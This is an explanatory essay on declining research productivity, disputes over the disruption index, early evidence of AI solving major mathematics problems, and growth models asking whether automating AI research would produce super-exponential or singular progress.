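
One explanation is the burden of knowledge, proposed by the economist Benjamin Jones (2009). Researchers have to learn what is already known before they can add to a field, and there is more to learn every year. They therefore start inventing later, specialize more narrowly and need larger teams to cover the same ground. Jones found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams were growing. On this account, the remaining discoveries may be as plentiful as ever but take longer to reach. AI might help, since a system that has already learned the literature doesn't need twenty years of education and can be copied without retraining.

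Research productivity could also fall for reasons other than ideas becoming harder to find. As the number of researchers grows, more of them may duplicate each other's work. Established companies may spend more on defending their market position than on inventing things, a possibility Bloom and colleagues raise themselves. Research may also attract less suitable people as it expands, which Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue would lower average productivity only temporarily. The adjustment for pay should account for some of this last effect, but only if pay reflects research talent.

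The most direct challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which first circulated in 2025. They object that Bloom and colleagues observe only growth, not ideas, and assume that ideas lead directly to growth. Fort and colleagues linked patents to census records for all US companies with employees from 1977 onward, so they could study how research leads to patents separately from how patents lead to growth.

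One study found that the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending had risen. It had fallen among the publicly traded companies that researchers usually study, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. Extra spending also came to yield more patents. A company that raised its research spending by 10 percent could expect about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 percent more by the mid-2010s. The link between patents and growth didn't weaken. When a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. However, growth unrelated to patents declined after the early 2000s.

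*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) supports part of this picture. In US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the returns to research and development rose sharply, but so did rivalry between companies, and research results seem to have become obsolete faster. Research can become more worthwhile for each company even if much of the gain comes from overtaking competitors, which would help explain why the whole economy doesn't grow faster.

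Fort and colleagues' results don't refute the original finding. They find the same gap in their own data, with research spending up threefold since 1977 and growth in sales per worker roughly flat. They also count patents as ideas, whereas Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a given percentage. If the number of new patents each year were constant, the flow of ideas would be steady by Fort and colleagues' definition, but the stock of patents would grow at a falling rate. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the flow, that their estimates aren't causal and that patents cover only some ideas.

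The disagreement is therefore mostly about the cause, which matters for AI. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if low output per researcher limits growth, adding huge numbers of AI researchers is the right remedy. If the obstacle is instead that good ideas spread slowly between companies or face closed markets, more researchers would produce more ideas without a matching rise in growth. (EIG, the Economic Innovation Group, employs one of the paper's authors, Nathan Goldschlag.) The challenge is weaker for chips and crops because Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself, so slow-moving markets can explain less of the decline.

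### Whether research has become less original

The claim about originality rests largely on one measure, the disruption index, also called the CD index. It uses later citations to judge whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. Suppose a new paper cites three older ones, and over the next five years ten papers cite either the new paper or at least one of the three. Six cite only the new paper, two cite it along with some of the older work, and two cite only the older work. The index is the number that cite the new paper alone, minus the number that cite both, divided by the total:

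(6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4

A score of 1 means that no one who cites the new paper also cites its predecessors, and a score of −1 means that everyone cites them together.

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published an analysis in Nature of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. According to Sobkowicz, the average disruptiveness index fell by around 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and around 80 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010. Breakthroughs still happened but made up a smaller share of published research.

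The example shows how bad data could produce such a decline. If a database is missing the new paper's reference list, later papers can't be counted as citing any of the works on that list. All eight papers that cite the new one then count as citing it alone, the other two drop out of the calculation, and the score rises from 0.4 to the maximum of 1. If reference lists are missing more often for old papers, early science will look more disruptive than it was.

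Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that this is what happened. The Economist reports that of a hundred papers they examined that a database listed as having no references, 93 did have references, as did 98 percent of a sample of patents. Nature published the critique on August 12, 2026, almost three years after Holst's team submitted it. VUB, the Brussels university where several of the critics work, announced that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction, but stressed that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. In 2024, the critics titled their paper *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, but they gave the Nature paper a more restrained title and wrote there only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline.

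Park, Leahey and Funk, the original team, had posted a reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), and a version appeared in Nature alongside the critique. They note that the hundred papers came from SciSciNet, a free database, whereas their own study used Web of Science, which is closed. Of the 48 papers that appear in both, 45 had their references properly recorded in Web of Science, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research. It included editorials, obituaries and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss, none of which would be expected to cite anything.

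More importantly, Park and colleagues still found a decline after using the critics' statistical adjustment. Between 1945 and 2010, the index for papers fell by 0.082, which they compare to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. That gap is only about 0.09 on an index that runs from −1 to 1, so the comparison may reflect how poorly the index identifies great work as much as how far science has declined. Both sides could be largely right, since a decline can be statistically solid and still be much smaller than the one that made headlines.

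Longer reference lists cause a separate problem. Suppose that in the example, authors start citing more generously. Three of the six papers that cited only the new one now add an older paper as well, and five more papers cite only the older work. The score falls to

(3 − 5) / 15 ≈ −0.13

although the new paper is exactly as original as before. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this effect accounts for the trend, and The Economist reports that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015 in their reanalysis. Their data start in 1995, however, and Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, reply that most of the fall came earlier.

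Wu and colleagues compiled 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness, and the large majority report a decline. This support is less independent than it seems, because three of the five researchers also wrote the 2023 paper, they found most of the studies by searching for work that cites four articles on the same measure, and twenty of the studies draw on a single database, Microsoft Academic Graph. The studies that don't use citations are more informative. One analyzed the wording of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others cover car models, mobile phones and Brazilian dance music, which have no clear bearing on scientific progress. The compilation also includes exceptions to the decline, such as fetal surgery and AI research after 2014, which suggest that young fields can still be disruptive.

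Li and colleagues (2025) found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same for sixty years. If the disruption index is a reasonable measure of breakthroughs, science produces about as many a year as it used to, along with far more routine work. Breakthroughs would then accumulate linearly while the number of papers grows exponentially, which would fit the evidence on rising effort.

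The disruption index may not measure disruption. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarizes an argument by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors that, in the social sciences, a high score often reflects relabeled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore one another. In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), Kedrick, Yang and colleagues instead looked for papers that link two concepts in a way that leaves an unexplored gap between neighboring ideas, as when a 1994 paper used DNA to solve a mathematical problem. The share of such papers has fallen steadily since about 1930. But Funk also co-wrote this paper, and he and his colleagues note that a crowded field would naturally have fewer gaps left to open.

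Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) found that in large fields, a flood of new papers doesn't replace the central works. Citations keep going to papers that are already famous, and it is hard for new ideas to get enough attention to become established. So a field could slow down while plenty of good ideas remain, because nobody can read everything. If AI's main effect is to produce more papers, this explanation is more worrying than the burden of knowledge.

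The dispute about the index is unresolved. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) used the dispute to argue for more open methods in research on science. Web of Science is closed, which makes it hard for outsiders to settle who is right. By October, Curry saw signs of a possible compromise (*Meta Morsels 3*, 2026).

### Whether AI has begun to reverse the slowdown

AI has clearly increased the number of papers researchers produce. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints and estimated that researchers who use language models publish between 24 and 89 percent more, depending on their field and background. But they also found that the new manuscripts used more complex language and were weaker in substance, so polished writing, which used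 to be a sign of good work, now tends to be a sign of weak work.

Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, probably in part because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The range of topics studied shrank by 4.6 percent with the adoption of AI, and engagement between scientists fell by 22 percent, as work moved toward areas with plenty of data. The narrowing of topics is fairly small, but it is the opposite of what we'd expect if AI were opening new fields.

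A growing share of science and engineering papers cite work that seems not to exist, which is one measurable decline in quality. About 1 in 435 papers from early 2026 did so, up from 1 in 1,600 in 2023, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). That share is still very small, and journals could catch most of these references automatically.

These studies all measure what happens when people use AI as an assistant. In mathematics, AI began solving major problems largely by itself in the autumn of 2026. La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a major open problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the same problem and had stored drafts in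 an OpenAI product. Buckmaster asked whether their work could have contributed to the solution. OpenAI at first said this was unlikely, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the use of its products had helped improve its models. Days later, it said that Buckmaster's prompts from the two months before the announcement could not have influenced the system.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Its model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's Alpöge and the company's AI system, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

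These results are the best evidence so far that AI can sharply reduce the human effort behind a discovery. Generations of mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The results also count against the idea that AI can only rearrange what people already know. OpenAI's October releases included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the study of what computers can calculate efficiently. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

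It is less clear that these solutions show a lasting rise in the growth rate of mathematics. The famous problems had piled up for more than a century, so a system that suddenly becomes good enough to solve many of them will work through a backlog. The rate of solutions would jump and then fall back, unless the systems kept improving or found equally good new problems. One autumn of results is too little evidence to tell a backlog from a permanently faster pace, let alone from one that keeps accelerating. Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to wait for an experiment.

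Mathematicians have also questioned whether solved problems are the right thing to count. In September, before most of these results, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Hard problems have been valuable largely because people had to develop new concepts to solve them, and those concepts proved useful elsewhere.

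The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates the concern. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. No person could read that, but everyone can be confident that the theorem is true. A 76,000-line version followed five days later, which suggests that understanding may come fairly quickly, perhaps with AI's help. The concern matters less for technology, where a working chip or drug is useful even if nobody fully understands it, than for science, where later discoveries depend on what earlier ones explain. But future AI systems might build on proofs that no human understands, in which case the bottleneck in human understanding would limit what people know more than it limited progress.

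It is well established that sustaining a given growth rate has taken more and more research in chips, most crops, much of medicine and the US economy as a whole. Even the critics of Bloom and colleagues find this pattern in their own data. Economists still disagree about how much of the increase comes from harder problems and how much from duplication, rivalry or ideas that spread too slowly. The evidence that research has become less original is weaker, because much of it depends on a disputed index. AI has greatly reduced the human effort needed for some discoveries in mathematics, but studies of other sciences so far mostly count papers and citations, which were growing exponentially long before AI.

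## When does automating research make growth super-exponential?

In most of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, maintaining a given growth rate has taken more and more researchers. AI could supply those researchers, and better AI could supply still more. Growth becomes super-exponential if the research workforce expands fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. Economists already had an equation for comparing these two effects, and most of the recent work on the intelligence explosion uses it.

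### Jones's law

The economist Charles Jones, later a co-author of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published the equation in 1995:

change in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labor and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ (lambda) captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because they repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta), which Bloom and colleagues estimated, captures ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives their equation for the growth rate, with λ added:

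growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1, a technology that is twice as advanced grows half as fast with the same researchers.

With β above zero, a constant number of human researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. Each advance makes the next one harder, and without more researchers to compensate, the growth rate falls toward zero. The technology still improves, but more slowly than exponentially. With β at 1, for example, it gains the same amount every year, so growth is linear and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

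A workforce that jumps in size and then stops growing has the same problem. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, that a technology is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, and that AI suddenly makes the research workforce ten times as large. The growth rate jumps tenfold. But after about ten months the technology is ten times as good, research is ten times as hard, and the growth rate is back where it started.

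Exponential growth requires a growing workforce. If research labor grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of the technology settles at (λ/β) × n. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. According to Ord, Jones used this result to explain steady economic growth, much as Davidson does.

### When AI is the research labor

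Now suppose that AI can do all the work of AI researchers, and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. Since the workforce doubles whenever A doubles, research labor is computing power, C, multiplied by A:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's law gives

change in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If computing power is fixed, this becomes the earlier equation in which the growth rate is proportional to A to the power p, with p = λ − β. A therefore reaches infinity in finite time when λ > β and grows exponentially when λ = β. When λ < β, its growth rate falls toward zero even though AI does all the research. The condition for acceleration, λ > β, is the same as r > 1.

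Ord uses r for the whole exponent in the first equation, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the returns to research. Both quantities have a threshold of 1, but they can differ elsewhere. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and the returns to research are 2.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show the same threshold without algebra in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In their toy model, each AI system writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, so one system needs two months, and two systems then fit on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so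 progress slows.

But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two systems finish it in a month and a half. If the requirement keeps growing by half each time, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Research still gets harder in this case, but more slowly than the workforce grows. The dividing line is a requirement that exactly doubles each time, from two papers to four and then eight.

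The following table uses the equation to show how many times more efficient the software has become for three values of r. It assumes that no effort is duplicated (λ = 1), computing power is fixed and the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| Months since full automation | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 18 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 16 | 190 |
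| 6 | 14 | 64 | infinite since month 4.8 |
| 12 | 46 | 4,100 | |

Each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last at r = 0.7, and about 21 percent less time at r = 1.5. Even at r = 0.7, progress is fast enough that automated research wouldn't be safe to ignore. Software becomes 46 times as efficient in the first year, then improves by a further factor of only about four in the second. Eth and Davidson thought that slowing progress like this might roughly match the yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time, and those systems were also benefiting from more and better chips.

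Whether growth accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on the individual values of λ and β. For example, r is 1.5 when λ is 1 and β is 0.67, as in the table, and also when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.33. With the second pair, each doubling takes only 11 percent less time than the one before. Heavy duplication of effort can therefore make the acceleration much more gradual without preventing it.

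### Where a faster exponential comes from

With fixed computing power, exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments could bring it about anyway by slowing AI research when progress seemed too fast and lifting the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as they imposed and relaxed lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

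There is a less delicate route if computing power keeps growing. Suppose that r is below 1 and that C grows at a constant rate c. Better software then can't sustain its own growth, but new computers keep adding automated researchers. Solving the equation for a constant growth rate gives

growth rate of A = c × r / (1 − r)

With r at 0.7, a human research staff that tripled every year would make software about 2.2 times as efficient each year. Automated researchers running on a stock of computers that tripled every year would make it about 13 times as efficient each year. Growth would be much faster but still exponential, as long as the stock of computers kept tripling every year.

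The standard model can therefore produce either shape. If r stays above 1, automation leads to super-exponential growth. If r is below 1 and computing power grows steadily, automation leads to a faster exponential, and the closer r is to 1, the faster that exponential is.

### What slowing discovery implies

In this model, the fall in research productivity, which people sometimes cite as evidence against an intelligence explosion, shows that β is above zero but not whether β is larger than λ.

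Three technologies could all grow by 35 percent a year while research effort grows by 7 percent a year in the first field, 35 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. Research productivity would be falling in all three, so ideas would be getting harder to find in each. But r, the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, would be 5 in the first, 1 in the second and 0.7 in the third. If AI took over the research and the number of AI researchers grew at the same rate as the technology, progress would accelerate in the first field, continue at a constant rate in the second and slow down in the third.

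The field with 7 percent growth in effort closely resembles computer chips, whose β of 0.2 implies an r of about 5 if there is no duplicated effort. That figure counts all research spending, including equipment, but AI would replace only the human thinking. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs, which lowers r to about 3. That is still well above the threshold, even though chips are one of the best-documented cases of declining research productivity.

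For the US economy as a whole, β is 3.4, so r is only about 0.3. If the number of AI researchers rose only in step with general productivity, growth would soon fade. This doesn't rule out the explosive growth that Davidson describes, in which rising output also pays for more AI systems. But the result depends heavily on which technology is considered, since the same equation predicts runaway progress in chips.

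The reasons for past slowdowns also matter. If the burden of knowledge was the main cause, AI systems could have a higher r than the human record suggests. If the main cause was that ideas spread slowly between companies, AI software is probably less affected than the wider economy, since a company can use its own improvements almost immediately.

### Estimates for AI software

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so every estimate of r is based on research done by humans. Researchers divide the rate of software improvement by the growth rate of research effort. They usually measure improvement by the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

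Eth and Davidson relied mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing systems need to learn from, and 3.5 for programs that solve problems in logic.

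AI may also be an unusually favorable kind of software. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of many kinds of algorithms, in which nearly half of the families had hardly become more efficient over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. The families that barely improved would have an r near zero if people had kept working on them.

Eth and Davidson put r for AI software between 1 and 4, partly because new capabilities add to the gains in efficiency. They lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because the computing power available for experiments would be fixed. Forethought's research note gives roughly even odds that better software alone would be enough to make progress accelerate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, attributes half of recent AI progress to software and simulates what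 automated researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of computing power. Its central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The most widely used estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). It measures research effort by counting published papers on image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error). Its central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 percent intervals are wide: 0.7 to 2.1 for image recognition, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, the only interval entirely above 1.

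Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, OpenAI's staff and computing budget after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Its staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and its spending on computing at about 1.3. With computing given two-thirds of the weight, research inputs grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which gives an r of 0.96. For language models, measuring effort by one company's inputs instead of by papers lowers r from nearly twice the threshold to just below it.

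More recent estimates also fall close to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* focuses on the cost of running AI systems rather than training them, since running costs determine how many automated researchers a company can afford. Its central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion in this model also requires AI to take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, but according to the paper, that figure should not be read as a probability because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

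Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. In their model, AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, while people still do much of the work, if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9 percent per point since AI coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

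The 15 percent threshold depends on r. If r were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and AI progress would already have passed it. Without a better estimate of r, it is hard to say how close the threshold is.

### How fast would progress accelerate?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, turn Ho and Whitfill's estimates into a timetable. Averaging over the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace of software progress, the growth rate is ten times as high after about eight and a half doublings, or about 17 months. A year of progress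 at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The weak point in this calculation is the λ of 1.40. It implies that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, which is the opposite of the duplicated effort that λ should capture. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic and blame the scarcity of data, though they hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. Keeping the ratio at about 1.4 but setting λ to 1 delays the tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23. Other values of r change the date much more:

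| r (with λ = 1) | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 14 months |
| 1.4 | 23 months |
| 1.2 | 3 years |
| 1.05 | 10 years |

If r were only slightly above 1, growth would still be super-exponential, but for several years it would be very hard to distinguish from exponential growth. The value of r is far too uncertain to predict whether the pace of progress would increase tenfold in three years or in ten.

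Full automation could also begin with a jump in the pace of progress, which would bring the date forward. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's computers could do the work of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues' timetable starts from the current pace, without any such jump. If automation first shortened the doubling time to one month, their values of λ and β would give a tenfold pace a little over two months later.

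### How reliable is r?

Counting papers or employees is a crude way to measure research effort because it misses relevant work done elsewhere. Modern language models use residual connections, a technique for training very deep networks that came out of image recognition, so a count of language papers misses some of the research they rely on. A count of OpenAI's staff also misses the university research that the company learns from. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would show slower growth in effort and therefore a higher r. However, effort may have grown much faster recently than these estimates assume. Cunningham and colleagues note a report by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months.

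The figures for software progress are no better. For most fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, not yearly efficiency data, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Their statistical method also started from assumptions under which exponential growth is the typical outcome. Because there was so little data to shift those assumptions, they may partly explain why some estimates of r are close to 1. Estimates of recent progress in training efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If research inputs tripled each year, using the highest estimate instead of the lowest would raise r from 1 to 2.1.

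The most serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. The amount used to train leading systems has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Some apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. If so, r would be lower when computing power is fixed. The transformer, for example, which is the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs.

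Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on scale. Counting that part alone would put r at about 0.1. This is by far the lowest estimate, and it is probably too pessimistic here, because automated researchers would start with today's enormous computers, on which innovations that need large scale already work. But it shows that the high estimates of r may describe software and hardware growing together better than they describe software improving by itself.

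The step L = C × A is exact if A is the efficiency of running AI systems, but most estimates of r use training efficiency. More efficient training gives a company better researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given improvement in quality is worth. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth only half a doubling of the workforce, growth would accelerate only with r above 2. A doubling of training efficiency could also be worth more than a doubling of the workforce, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace a brilliant one. Ord regards the efficiency model as something like a lower bound because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

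Jones's law may fail at such speeds. Economists have tested it on economies that grow by a few percent a year. It places no limit on how much work researchers can do at once, which implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. But real experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Even if r is above 1 now, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. Chan and colleagues' calculation requires r to stay the same while software becomes about 360 times as efficient, which would take just over three years at today's pace. If λ is 1 and r is the same, software must become about 3,900 times as efficient before r falls. We don't know whether software can improve that much more, and we can't tell from a single average over the past decade when r will start to fall.

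Progress can stay fast even if r falls. If r drifted from above 1 to 0.7 while computing power kept growing at a steady rate c, growth would be super-exponential for a time and then settle into a faster exponential, with a growth rate of c × r / (1 − r).

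## Can a feedback loop keep speeding up, or does it settle at a faster exponential?

In the equations for automated research, progress is continuous and every improvement to AI immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, an improvement can't help with further research until people or AI systems have designed, trained and tested it. The growth rate may therefore stop rising once this delay can't get any shorter.

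In the February 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute, Hall claimed that positive feedback loops produce only exponentials. This is true if every trip around the loop takes the same time and improves the technology by the same proportion. But the loop Hall described may not meet the first condition. Hall wrote that a smarter-than-human AI could build its successor "more quickly, more easily, or with less resources" than people built it, and so on with each later version. If each version takes less time to build than the last, growth is faster than exponential.

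In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord concludes that super-exponential growth is fairly easy to produce, that singular growth is much harder, and that a period of acceleration would probably end in a faster exponential.

### Super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity

Ord begins with a general equation in which the speed of progress depends on the level already reached:

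change in A per year = f(A)

The growth rate is f(A) divided by A. If it rises without limit as A increases, growth is super-exponential. To find out whether growth is also singular, we need the total time that A takes to reach infinity. Each small gain takes a time equal to the gain divided by f(A), and adding up all these times gives

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

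Growth is singular if this total is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

In model S, the super-exponential example from earlier, the growth rate rose in proportion to A to the power 0.2, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of A, so that f(A) = kA log A. Each doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm, so if A starts near 1, its growth rate is ten times as high after ten doublings as after one. The doublings therefore shorten roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Growth is still super-exponential, but the sum of these fractions has no limit, so infinitely many doublings no longer fit into a finite time.

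The result is a double exponential, in which the number of doublings grows exponentially. If A starts at 10 and its number of zeros doubles every year, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. However large A becomes, it is finite on every date.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had explored the same boundary in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), where he assumed that computers add to the world's knowledge in proportion to their speed. Growth is then exponential if their speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but it reaches a singularity if their speed rises with the square of knowledge, which surprised Moravec. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that growth proportional to any power of A above 1 produces a singularity, though a power of 1.01 puts it 100 times as far away as a power of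 2. Growth proportional to A times its logarithm is double exponential and has no singularity, but squaring the logarithm produces one.

Growth by A log A could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the research community grows. But a little duplicated effort, or a little extra difficulty in finding ideas, would prevent it. Ord says this kind of growth would be an interesting footnote if the model left out the time each trip around the loop takes. Including that time makes it far more likely.

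### Loops that take time

Even the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker grows in steps, because each louder sound has to travel back to the microphone. If they are 30 meters apart, the volume jumps about every tenth of a second. A smooth equation describes this growth well because the steps are so short, whereas the steps in AI research can take months.

Singular growth is impossible if every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, even if the trips keep getting shorter. By any given date, the loop has completed a finite number of trips, and each has added a finite amount. Suppose that each trip takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. If A instead grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it reaches infinity after exactly one year, when the stepwise version has only doubled.

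Ord's theorem states exactly when a loop of this kind produces a singularity. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive trips, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be their gains. Growth is singular if, and only if,

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound

This follows because infinitely many trips finish by a finite date if the generation times have a finite sum, and those trips carry A past every level if the gains have no finite sum. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many trips can finish by any date, and if the gains have a finite sum, A never gets past a certain level. Ord calls the requirement on generation times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

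A simple example comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in a version that Ord tidied up. Suppose that AI takes over the research that makes computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on the faster computers, so they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each trip only doubles the speed, just as in ordinary exponential growth. The singularity comes entirely from the shrinking generation time.

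The original model, a pair of equations in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also included the money spent on AI researchers. It reached infinity after about four and a half to 21 and a half years, depending on the budget. In one scenario, which began around 2025 with spending of ten million dollars a year, this took about 11 years. Solomonoff warned that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He called infinity "a bit high" as a forecast but thought a hundredfold increase in scientific capacity was very likely in those 11 years.

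According to Ord, Moravec refined the argument by showing that the total time can be finite even if the computers don't keep doubling in speed. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first trip takes two years, the trips take about 3.3 years in total. But if the nth generation is only n times as fast, the trips take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and the total grows without limit.

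In Ord's example, by contrast, the gains get bigger but the time between them stays the same. A measure grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If these percentages are the actual monthly gains and the pattern continues, the measure grows about 310-fold in the first year and about 260,000-fold in the second. At the first month's rate it would take about seven months to double, but by the tenth month it doubles in one. The doubling time keeps falling toward zero, but each month adds only a finite amount, so the measure never becomes infinite. A falling doubling time is therefore a sign of super-exponential growth but not of singular growth.

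| Gain per trip | Length of each trip | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportion | Always the same | Exponential |
| Rising proportion | Always the same | Super-exponential but never infinite |
| Same proportion | Half as long each time | Singular |
| Same proportion | Shrinks to a minimum | Accelerates, then becomes a faster exponential |

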